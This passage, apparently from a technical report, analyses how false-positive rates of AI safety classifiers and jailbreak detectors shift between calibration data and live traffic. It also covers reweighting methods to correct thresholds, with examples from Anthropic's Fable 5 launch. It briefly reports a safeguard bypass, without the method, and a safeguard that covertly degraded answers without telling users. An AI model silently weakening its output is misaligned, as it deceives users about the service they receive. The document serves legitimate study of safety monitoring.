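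The rate therefore rises if the harmless inputs that the classifier tends to flag grow faster than harmless traffic as a whole.

Say that the example's harmless traffic consists of everyday requests and biology questions.

| | Flagged by mistake | Share before | False flags a day | Share after | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.01% | 95% | 95 | 80% | 80 |
| Biology questions | 0.81% | 5% | 405 | 20% | 1,618 |
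| All harmless traffic | | 100% | 500 | 100% | 1,698 |

The false-positive rate starts at 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.81% = 0.05%, equal to the limit. After biology questions grow from 5% to 20% of harmless traffic, it is 0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 0.81% = 0.17%. The classifier, the threshold and the chance that any given question is flagged have not changed. Biology questions were originally 5% of harmless traffic but caused 81% of the false flags, so each percentage point they gain adds about 80 false flags a day.

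If biology questions fell to 1% instead, the rate would drop to about 0.018%, and the operator would miss harmful requests that it could have caught within its false-positive budget. Whatever the mix, the rate stays between 0.01% and 0.81%. An operator that wanted protection against any mix of the two groups could hold each group's rate to 0.05%, but it would miss more harmful biology requests. These figures depend on new biology questions resembling the old ones. If students wrote the old ones and virologists write the new ones, the false-positive rate on biology questions may no longer be 0.81%.

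Fawcett and Flach describe the same problem in detecting mobile-phone fraud. Legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and each group has its own calling pattern. If one group grows faster than the others, the false-positive rate can change even though nobody behaves differently.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how much new harmless inputs can raise the false-positive rate of a text-similarity rule that monitors AI agents. At the threshold used in the experiment, the rule flagged none of the harmless calibration replies, 192 from each of two models. On harmless replies to new request templates with new source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because if the calibration replies were independent, zero alerts in 192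 would rule out a true rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Covariate shift usually changes prevalence as well. If 1% of biology requests and about 0.05% of everyday requests are harmful, overall prevalence rises from 0.1% to about 0.24% as biology grows to 20% of traffic. Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of two classes whose inputs never overlap. Every input is certainly harmful or certainly harmless, so a change in prevalence alone leaves η unchanged and satisfies both definitions. With such a change, all harmless inputs have the same weight, (1 − π_target)/(1 − π_source), which cancels the fraction in the formula and leaves q₀ equal to p₀.

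If biology made up 20% of harmless traffic, and assuming for simplicity that prevalence and detection did not change, the flag rate would rise from 0.13% to about 0.25%. An increase in familiar attacks that raised prevalence to 0.25% would produce the same flag rate while the false-positive rate stayed within budget. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, acknowledges a similar ambiguity in a monitor that compares recent scores with older ones, because either a change in the proportion of harmful prompts or a change in wording can set off the alarm.

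### Why the ideal ranking survives

The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the best rule for the target flags the inputs with the highest η_target(x). Under covariate shift η_target equals η_source, so the ranking that was best on the source is still best. Only the threshold has to change, because the share of harmless traffic above it has changed. In the biology example, the operator can keep the same classifier but has to raise the threshold until the combined rate is back at 0.05%. Posterior drift also preserves the ranking. Scott uses this to find the best rule under a cap on the share of all traffic flagged, which an operator can enforce using only unlabelled traffic.

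This argument applies to the ideal score, the true probability of harm given the whole input. A learned score can give the same value to inputs that differ in how likely they are to be harmful. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to two kinds of request, coded questions about weapons, half of which are harmful, and questions about laboratory protocols, 1% of which are. It gives 0.8 to a third kind, 10% of which are harmful. If the first two kinds are equally common in the source, a score of 0.9 means a 25.5% chance of harm, and it makes sense to flag those requests first. If protocol questions then become twenty times as common, a score of 0.9 means a 3.3% chance of harm, lower than the 10% chance at 0.8, although no individual request has become more or less likely to be harmful. The ideal score would give the three kinds 50%, 1% and 10%, so it would still rank them correctly.

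Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that two populations related by covariate shift may lose that relation when a score or a flag replaces the full input. The relation survives every such shift (among inputs that occur in the source) only if the score is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information in the input about whether the item is harmful. The true probability of harm is sufficient, but a learned score rarely is. Label shift does not have this problem, because if harmless items keep their distribution, so does any score computed from them.

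To meet the budget with an imperfect score, an operator needs to know the score distribution of harmless target items, which it cannot safely infer from score counts. In the example with coded questions, items scoring 0.9 become 10.5 times as common, but the harmless ones among them become 13.6 times as common, so a correction based on score counts would underestimate the growth in false flags.

Training can add to the problem. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a classifier can do worse under covariate shift unless it was already optimal. If a model is too simple to match the true probabilities everywhere, training on source data favours accuracy where source inputs are common. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023) shows that such a model needs importance weights in training to find its best approximation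 for the target, whereas a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities may not. A small probe is more likely than a large language model to be too simple in this way.

### Does covariate shift describe harmful content?

The covariate-shift assumption is most plausible when people label texts by reading them. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) distinguishes tasks in which annotators label an existing text from tasks in which something hidden, such as the writer's mood, produced the text. A new mix of texts gives annotators no reason to judge a given text differently, but when a hidden cause produced the texts, their mix and the meaning of each one may change together. The paper's review of about 30 published studies of adaptation to new data fits this distinction. Classifying a writer's intent can be either kind of task, depending on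 whether a reader or the writer provides the label.

New user groups and new products fit covariate shift fairly well. A question about growing bacteria should get the same label whether it arrives through a general chatbot or a new product for schools. González and colleagues give a similar example from Twitter, which doubled its maximum tweet length in 2017. Positive and negative tweets both became longer, but a given text was no more likely to be positive than before.

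Rewriting a policy breaks the covariate-shift assumption, because the same post can then get a different label. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a test set of 50,000 user posts in which a policy update changed 10,000 labels. The set was built to study policy changes, so a typical update may not change one in five labels. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that adapting to this kind of change, called concept shift, is impossible without labelled target data. A platform that rewrites its own policy is better off than this suggests, because it knows when the rule changed and can relabel its old calibration examples under the new policy.

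An innocent word can become code for a drug without notice. The same message is then more likely to be harmful, and old labels that were correct when assigned become wrong. Leong lists this language drift, along with users who mix languages and attackers who adapt, among the reasons future traffic may not resemble the calibration data. A word that never occurred in the source poses a different problem because, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out, the source then gives no value of η to carry over.

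Missing intent is harder to deal with. For dual-use requests such as penetration testing, the probability that a given text is harmful depends on who is sending it that month. If that probability changes, the formula for q₀(x) needs another factor:

(1 − η_target(x)) / (1 − η_source(x))

The factor is close to 1 for most traffic, because η is tiny before and after the shift, but not for flagged exchanges. In the example, 62% of the 1,300 daily flags are correct. Suppose the same texts keep arriving in the same numbers, but more of the senders are now professionals with permission, so only half of the flagged exchanges are harmful. False flags rise from 500 to 650 a day, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.065%. The covariate-shift formula would predict no change, because every importance weight is 1.

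*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes changes in how labels depend on inputs to variables missing from tabular data about people. It contrasts this with image recognition, where people label images consistently and mostly the inputs change. Its method uses a language model to take in extra context that may stand in for the missing variables. For a harm classifier, that context could include the customer's verified occupation or the product's stated purpose. Identical requests from different senders would then count as different inputs, so a change in who sends them would be closer to a covariate shift.

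## Measured false-positive rates on test data and live traffic

Jailbreak detectors calibrated on tidy written instructions have flagged harmless prompts from real users at up to six times the intended rate. Classifiers that Anthropic calibrated on public chatbot conversations flagged less live traffic than intended. A high rate in live use can also be deliberate, as it largely was when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

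### Thresholds set on written instructions

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions for training chatbots. They set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of the prompts, or ten, scored above it. They then applied that threshold to harmless prompts that real users had typed into chatbots, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

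Four of the detectors use the chatbot's internal computation. MTK identifies which stored examples, harmless or malicious, lie closest to a prompt at each layer of the model. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change if it were trained on the prompt, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures activation patterns associated with refusal, and the fourth is a linear activation probe. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and scores how improbable its wording is. Each of the five ran on four chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which makes 20 detector-model pairs.

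MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across models, instead of 5%. GradSafe's reached 30.4% on Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded 5%, one of them by only 0.2 percentage points.

Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push a measured rate to about 9%. Most pairs exceeded that, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The order-statistic rule of Tong, Feng and Li would have allowed only four of the 200 prompts to score above the threshold, giving an average false-positive rate of 2.5% on Dolly-like prompts. This stricter threshold protects against an unlucky sample of Dolly prompts but doesn't account for the difference between Dolly prompts and those from real users.

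Neither the size of the calibration set nor explicit jailbreak attempts explain the false-positive rates. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates than the Dolly thresholds did. When the researchers removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, the rates barely changed.

Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason is that 300 of their 800 harmless reference examples come from Dolly. The calibration prompts were not among those 300, but they came from the same collection, so the detectors had already learned from similar prompts. An operator that splits one curated data set into training and calibration parts runs the same risk. The shared source cannot be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity did not learn from Dolly and still went over the limit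 on ToxicChat with all four models.

Some of the WildChat "false positives" may be harmful prompts that software mislabeled as harmless, but such errors would have to be very common to explain the results. The linear probe on Mistral flagged 25.6% of the WildChat prompts labeled harmless. For its true false-positive rate to be 5%, about 22% of those prompts would have to be harmful, and the probe would have to flag every one of them.

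A more serious limitation is that the four chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to detectors built on current models.

### Recalibrating on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on roughly 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

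With the higher thresholds, the linear probe's average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The probe could not reach the original rates while keeping false positives to 5% on real traffic. An operator that tested its detector with the Dolly threshold would have believed it was catching nearly every attack on Llama-2 within its false-positive budget, but the detector would have flagged about a fifth of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

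The table gives the lowest and highest result for each detector across the four models. Both detection columns use thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold | Detection rate at a 5% budget | Detection rate at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
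| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 12.1% to 25.2% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

At the 1% budget, no detector caught even half of the attacks on average. On Llama-3, MTK scored an attack above a harmless prompt 96.2% of the time, but it caught only 17.4% of attacks at 1%. The threshold for a strict budget depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and those outscored many of the attacks. MTK's detection rates may even overstate its performance, because Tehabsim and colleagues used the random seeds that came with its published code. Of about 50 seeds they tried, those gave the best or second-best overall ranking of attacks above harmless prompts.

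A small error in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Even slight chance variation in the calibration set could therefore shift the threshold enough to make the detector miss most of these attacks.

At the 1% budget, the four internal detectors had false-positive rates of 0.4% to 2.0%, or 2 to 10 false flags in 500 test prompts. At the example's budget of 0.05%, the same test would produce an average of 0.25 false flags, too few to show whether thresholds transfer better or worse at such low rates. Testing that would require much larger data sets, which production systems have.

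### From public conversations to production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues measured how often several of Anthropic's classifier systems refused production traffic. An older system used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. A newer one used a single classifier that read the reply together with the prompt. They set each system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. In a million exchanges, that would be 730 and 380 refusals instead of the expected 1,000.

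A third system put a classifier that needs less compute in front of the main one and refused 0.036%. The main classifier alone would have refused 0.1% of WildChat. The drop is not due only to different traffic, because the first stage could clear exchanges before they reached the main classifier. The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it scored traffic without acting on it. Its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a second look, roughly 110 exchanges for every one that the full system flagged.

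These are all flag rates. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate may be far below the flag rate but cannot be much above it. The drop from 0.1% to 0.038% could mean that the classifier flagged fewer harmless exchanges, that fewer users asked for anything harmful, or both.

Chance may also explain some of the gap. If a calibration set holds 10,000 conversations, a 0.1% threshold depends on the ten with the highest scores, and the threshold's true false-positive rate typically varies by about a third from one such set to another. That variation could easily explain a drop from 0.1% to 0.073%, but a drop to 0.038% would be harder to attribute to chance.

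The two systems had the same target rate on the same public data, but one refused about half as much production traffic as the other. They guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, so their users may have differed. The classifiers also differed, and each flags different harmless requests. No single correction factor converts WildChat rates to live-traffic rates for every classifier.

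Dolly probably contains fewer of the harmless requests that classifiers tend to flag than production traffic does, and WildChat probably contains more. Dolly's writers wrote clear instructions, while real users also send slang, role-play and pasted fragments, which many detectors seem prone to flag. WildChat comes from a free public chatbot, where people may experiment and provoke more than customers of a paid product do. That difference would explain the lower production rates, although Cunningham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

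The direction of the error also depends on the classifier. With the Dolly threshold, HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged only 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts and 1.6% of harmless WildChat prompts, while most other detectors flagged far more than 5%. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered it and raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

An operator will probably hear complaints from blocked users if the threshold is too low for live traffic. A threshold that is too high lets more harmful exchanges through, but the operator is unlikely to hear about it because the people who sent them have no reason to report it.

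### Strictness by choice in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered, on average, "in less than 5% of sessions".

That is up to a hundred times the example's budget of 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure includes requests that the company meant to divert, and it counts sessions, not exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges, each equally and independently likely to be flagged, flagging 5% of sessions would correspond to flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. Counting sessions still partly reflects how users are affected, because one early false flag can affect every later answer. According to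 Anthropic's help page, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back.

Much of the strictness was deliberate, including the block on most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet built narrower safeguards. It later explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In cybersecurity, the classifiers blocked a much larger "safety margin" of probably benign requests than in any earlier launch.

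The false-positive rate rose again at the end of June. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. This increase did not require a change in traffic, because the same request from a programmer could be allowed before the update and blocked after it.

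Users complained about false positives from the start. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about blocks on benign messages and on a request to edit an application security architect's résumé. Another user asked for permission to use the model on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research. The headline is misleading because the 5% covers every kind of fallback, not just blocked greetings. Security researchers objected that even simple code analysis set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

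Complaints show that false positives happen, but not how often. The cause is also not always clear, since a file or search result that the classifiers also checked may have triggered a block that follows a greeting.

Users could not complain about interventions that were hidden from them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that another safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop competing language models. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

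*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The questions came from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
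| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The write-up emphasizes that high-school biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions each, a difference of four could be chance. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject.

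Anthropic had said that most biology requests would be diverted, so a rate of 15 out of 15 may reflect a strict policy rather than a threshold that failed to transfer to live traffic. Comparing the rates on the calibration set and in live use would help distinguish the two. If the classifier already flags nearly all harmless biology questions in the calibration set, the operator chose or at least accepted that result. If it flags 1% there and 20% in live traffic, the traffic differs from the calibration set in a way that raises the rate. Outsiders see only the live rate, so they can measure how strict the system is but can't determine the cause.

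### What the later improvements measure

Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% in August by retraining the classifier, not by matching its calibration set more closely to live traffic. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and generated new training data from those rules. The retrained classifier should rank requests better, whereas raising the threshold alone would have let more dangerous requests through.

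In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the 85% figure, but as the reduction in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure had covered all biology-related fallbacks. Research questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so both figures can be correct only if elementary questions originally made up nearly all the fallbacks. The September figure is more informative for a medical student than for a virologist, who might have noticed no change.

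The same announcement reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards in an average Claude Code session. It attributes this partly to a policy change, since Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones 40 times on the same work. If 25 of the 60 blocks that disappeared were vulnerability searches that the old policy meant to stop, the classifier made only 35 fewer mistakes. The other 25 disappeared because the policy changed, which is deliberate concept shift. An operator tracking its false-positive rate has to count the two separately, or it will overstate how much the classifier improved.

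Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a measurement closer to a false-positive rate on real traffic. The company sampled cyber-related traffic and used a language model to identify purely defensive sessions, such as patching known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The sessions came from users of two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. People who choose Fable may bring longer and harder tasks, which would make the source distribution differ from the target. The count also excludes blocks on borderline sessions that the language model classified as not purely defensive.

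The system card also reports that Fable 5, used without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), refused 0.01% of benign prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Anthropic ran this test with the extra production safeguards turned off, so it measured only the model's own refusals. Users' sessions also went through classifiers, so the low refusal rate is consistent with the product switching models in several percent of sessions.

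Relaxing a safeguard can change the traffic as well. If biologists stopped using Fable 5 in June because it kept switching models, some may have returned after August, and biology would make up a larger share of requests. That would raise the overall false-positive rate again. Tests on a fixed set of questions, run before and after the update, would not detect this increase.

### The average and the rate one profession meets

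Even when fewer than 5% of sessions fall back on average, a group that makes up several percent of all sessions could fall back every time. In a hypothetical example, 2% of sessions concern biology, 90% of those fall back, and the overall fallback rate is 5%. Biology then accounts for 1.8 of the 5 percentage points. If an update cuts biology fallbacks by 85%, the rate for biology users drops from 90% to 13.5%, which makes the product much more useful to them. The overall rate drops only from 5% to about 3.5%, which an operator could mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

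The safeguard against building rival models is a more extreme case. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent traffic in proportion to their number, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% or more of it. AI developers probably send more than their share, which would lower this figure, but it would still be far above 0.03%. The 30% is not a false-positive rate either, because some of this traffic is what Anthropic wanted to hinder.

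The average is also a poor guide for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined rate of 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. The benchmark's tasks are harder and more technical than ordinary use, and evidently closer to what the classifiers are meant to detect.

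Two classifiers with the same average false-positive rate can also spread their errors differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separately trained classifiers, all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe was almost as good as the better of these classifiers at stopping attacks, but it flagged benign scientific requests more often. An operator looking only at the overall refusal rate would have missed this difference, though scientists would have noticed it. The probe's false-positive rate would also rise more if scientists became a larger share of users.

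Anthropic has started to apply different safeguards to different groups of users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to approved organisations in those fields. This makes Fable's strict setting more tolerable, because a virologist with a good reason can get access through Mythos. It also removes vetted professionals, and their many harmless but suspicious-looking requests, from Fable's traffic. Anyone who has not applied, or whom Anthropic turns down, is still subject to the strict safeguards. On its help page, Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though the models can assist with routine security tasks.

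Checking a budget for one group takes as many harmless examples from that group as checking it for everyone takes from all traffic. To check it for biology users, the operator in the example would need at least 5,990 harmless biology questions. If biology is 5% of harmless traffic, as in the earlier example, getting that many from a random sample would take about 120,000 harmless exchanges.

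## Reweighting labelled data to match live traffic

If covariate shift holds, an operator can correct its threshold for a new mix of inputs without labelling any live traffic. To do this, it counts each labelled source example in proportion to its importance weight w(x). If biology questions have become four times as common, each biology question in the calibration set counts as four.

### From weights to a threshold

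The operator needs a labelled calibration set and two unlabelled samples of inputs, one from the source and one from live traffic. It estimates w(x) by comparing the two samples and gives every harmless calibration example its weight. For any threshold t, it can then compute

estimated target rate = (total weight of harmless examples scoring above t) / (total weight of all harmless examples)

The operator computes the weights from harmful and harmless traffic together because it cannot separate the two in unlabelled data. Weights for harmless traffic alone would differ only by a common factor, which cancels in the ratio.

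Suppose the calibration set holds 100,000 harmless exchanges. In the earlier example, biology questions grow from 5% to 20% of harmless traffic, and everyday requests shrink from 95% to 80%. Each everyday request therefore gets a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.842.

| | Examples | Flagged, on average | Weight | Weighted examples | Weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 95,000 | 9.5 | 0.842 | 80,000 | 8 |
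| Biology questions | 5,000 | 40.5 | 4 | 20,000 | 162 |
| All harmless examples | 100,000 | 50 | | 100,000 | 170 |

The estimated rate is 170/100,000, or 0.17%, which is the rate that live traffic actually has after the shift.

To bring the rate back to 0.05%, the operator goes through the harmless examples from the highest score down, adding up their weights, and stops before the sum exceeds 0.05% of the total weight. Here that limit is 50. Each biology question has a weight of 4, so if the highest scores all belong to biology questions, only 12 examples can lie above the threshold, compared with 50 without weights.

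A threshold chosen this way has no margin for random variation in the calibration set. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, simulated the procedure with exactly known weights, and the error rate still exceeded its limit for about half of the calibration sets.

### A test that allows for chance

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, supply the missing margin with a statistical test. Their difficulty was that the false-positive rate is a share of harmless live traffic, and nobody knows exactly how much of the live traffic is harmless. A rearrangement gets rid of the unknown quantity. A threshold breaks the budget if

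P_target(flagged and harmless) > α × P_target(harmless)

Replacing P_target(harmless) with 1 − P_target(harmful) and moving that term to the left gives

P_target(flagged and harmless) + α × P_target(harmful) > α

The left side is now an average over all live traffic. A flagged harmless exchange contributes 1, a harmful exchange contributes α, and a harmless exchange that passes contributes 0. Harmful exchanges contribute exactly α because an item equal to the limit cannot push the average from one side of the limit to the other. Under covariate shift, any average over the target equals a weighted average over the source, so the condition becomes

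E_source[w(X) × (1{flagged, harmless} + α × 1{harmful})] > α

where 1{…} equals 1 if the description fits the example and 0 otherwise. The operator can estimate everything on the left from labelled source data and weights. In the biology example the left side is about 0.17%, well above 0.05%.

The operator then tests thresholds one at a time, starting with the highest, and accepts each one only if it can reject, at level δ, the hypothesis that the threshold breaks the budget. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Testing many thresholds needs no extra correction, because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only by rejecting the first true hypothesis in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This scheme comes from Learn then Test, the method that Rava and Gang used as a baseline.

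The binomial calculation behind the order-statistic rule does not work for this test, because a weighted loss can take many values besides 0 and 1. Almeida and colleagues use a p-value based on betting instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, on one labelled example after another, that the average loss is below the limit. If B is the largest possible weight, dividing each weighted loss by B puts it between 0 and 1. Calling the result L, each example multiplies the capital by

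1 − ν × (L − α/B)

The stake ν lies between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier examples, and is larger when their losses have varied little. If the threshold actually breaks the budget, the game is unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The p-value is 1 divided by the highest capital reached, so at δ = 5% a threshold passes once the capital has grown twentyfold.

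The order of the examples can affect the result. If the calibration set begins with a long run of requests from a group that rarely triggers false flags, the capital may reach 20 before the difficult groups appear. Almeida and colleagues suggest shuffling the data several times and averaging the capital over the orders.

Large weights make the test slow to accept anything, because an example with no loss multiplies the capital by at most 1 + α/B. With a budget of 0.05% and no weights, the capital needs about 6,000 such examples to reach 20, which is practically the same minimum as under the order-statistic rule. With weights of up to 4 it needs about 24,000, and with weights of up to 200 about 1.2 million.

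### Discarding examples instead of weighting them

Rejection sampling turns the source into a smaller data set with the target's mix. The operator keeps each labelled example with probability w(x)/B. In the biology example B is 4, so the operator keeps every biology question and about 21% of the everyday requests. From 100,000 harmless examples, this leaves 5,000 biology questions and about 20,000 everyday requests, so biology makes up 20% of the sample, as it does in live traffic. The operator can then apply the ordinary order-statistic rule to this sample.

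On average, n/B examples survive. A single rare group with a weight of 200 would reduce 100,000 examples to 500, even if that group never triggered a false flag. The threshold also depends on the random draw, and Pournaderi points out that two analysts with the same calibration data will get different results.

Rejection sampling discards some labelled examples but lets the operator use an exact binomial calculation, whereas methods that keep all the weighted examples rely on more conservative inequalities. Pournaderi compared rejection sampling with a weighted threshold that includes a safety margin. The weighted threshold tends to do better with large calibration sets and with shifts that give a few inputs very large weights, while rejection sampling with a cap on the weights tends to do better with small calibration sets and mild shifts. The comparison did not include the betting test.

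### Results on fraud and on images

Almeida and colleagues tried their test on a public bank-fraud data set. They divided it into three domains by client credit risk (low, medium and high) and used each in turn as the target, with the other two as the source. They assigned records to domains using the credit-risk score and chance, but not the fraud label, so covariate shift held by construction. The limit on the false-positive rate was 5%, with 95% confidence. For each target, they repeated the calibration 1,000 times on different subsets of the source and reported the 95th percentile of the false-positive rates.

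When the high-risk domain was the target, ignoring the shift gave a false-positive rate of about twice the budget. For the other two domains, the unweighted thresholds were stricter than the budget required, so they missed fraud they could have caught. Weighting and rejection sampling both kept the rate within the 5% budget in nearly all cases. The exception was the medium-risk domain, where the rate exceeded the budget by about 0.25 percentage points. Weighting missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling, and the betting p-value missed less fraud than either of two alternatives based on standard inequalities.

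Almeida and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in the estimated weights. They estimated the weights once, from all the available data, and reused them in every run, so the 1,000 runs show how the method performs with an unlucky calibration set but give little evidence of how it performs with unlucky weight estimates. A gap of 0.25 points is a twentieth of a 5% budget but five times the budget in the example. However, an error in the weights might produce a gap of a different size at a much higher threshold.

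The test also requires a value for B. Almeida and colleagues used the largest estimated weight, but the sample may have missed larger ones. When they multiplied B by up to three as a precaution, the thresholds became stricter and the classifier missed more fraud.

In their image experiment, the covariate shift assumption did not hold. The experiment used DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, including photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. The model gave each picture a set of possible labels, which was meant to leave out the correct label at most 10% of the time. Each style served as the target in turn, with all six together as the source. The methods met the limit only for photographs and "quickdraw" drawings. For the other four styles, weighting brought the error rate closer to 10% but not below it.

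The way they computed the weights may have contributed. Comparing whole images was impractical, so they compared the model's scores for the possible labels. Tasche's result implies that covariate shift may hold for the images but not for the scores. A sketch and a photograph can receive the same scores even though the model is right less often about the sketch, and any weight based on those scores will be the same for both.

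### Estimating the weights

The most common way to estimate w(x) is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell source inputs from live ones. It needs no harm labels, because the operator knows where each input came from. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability p̂(x) of being live, then

w(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x))

In the biology example, a perfect domain classifier would give biology questions an 80% probability of coming from live traffic, which corresponds to a weight of 4, and everyday requests a probability of about 46%. If the labelled and live samples differ in size, every weight is multiplied by the same factor. This factor cancels in the estimated rate but not in the test of Almeida and colleagues, which requires the weights to average 1 over the source.

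Small errors in p̂(x) change the weight most when p̂(x) is near 1. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the weight from 99 to 999. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that a random forest domain classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and hence an infinite weight, so they limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

Kernel mean matching, which Almeida and colleagues used, looks directly for weights that make the source's averages equal the target's. Many sets of weights could match a single average, such as the share of questions about biology, so the method matches a very large family of averages at once. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, defines this family. The method also requires the weights to average roughly 1, and usually caps each weight.

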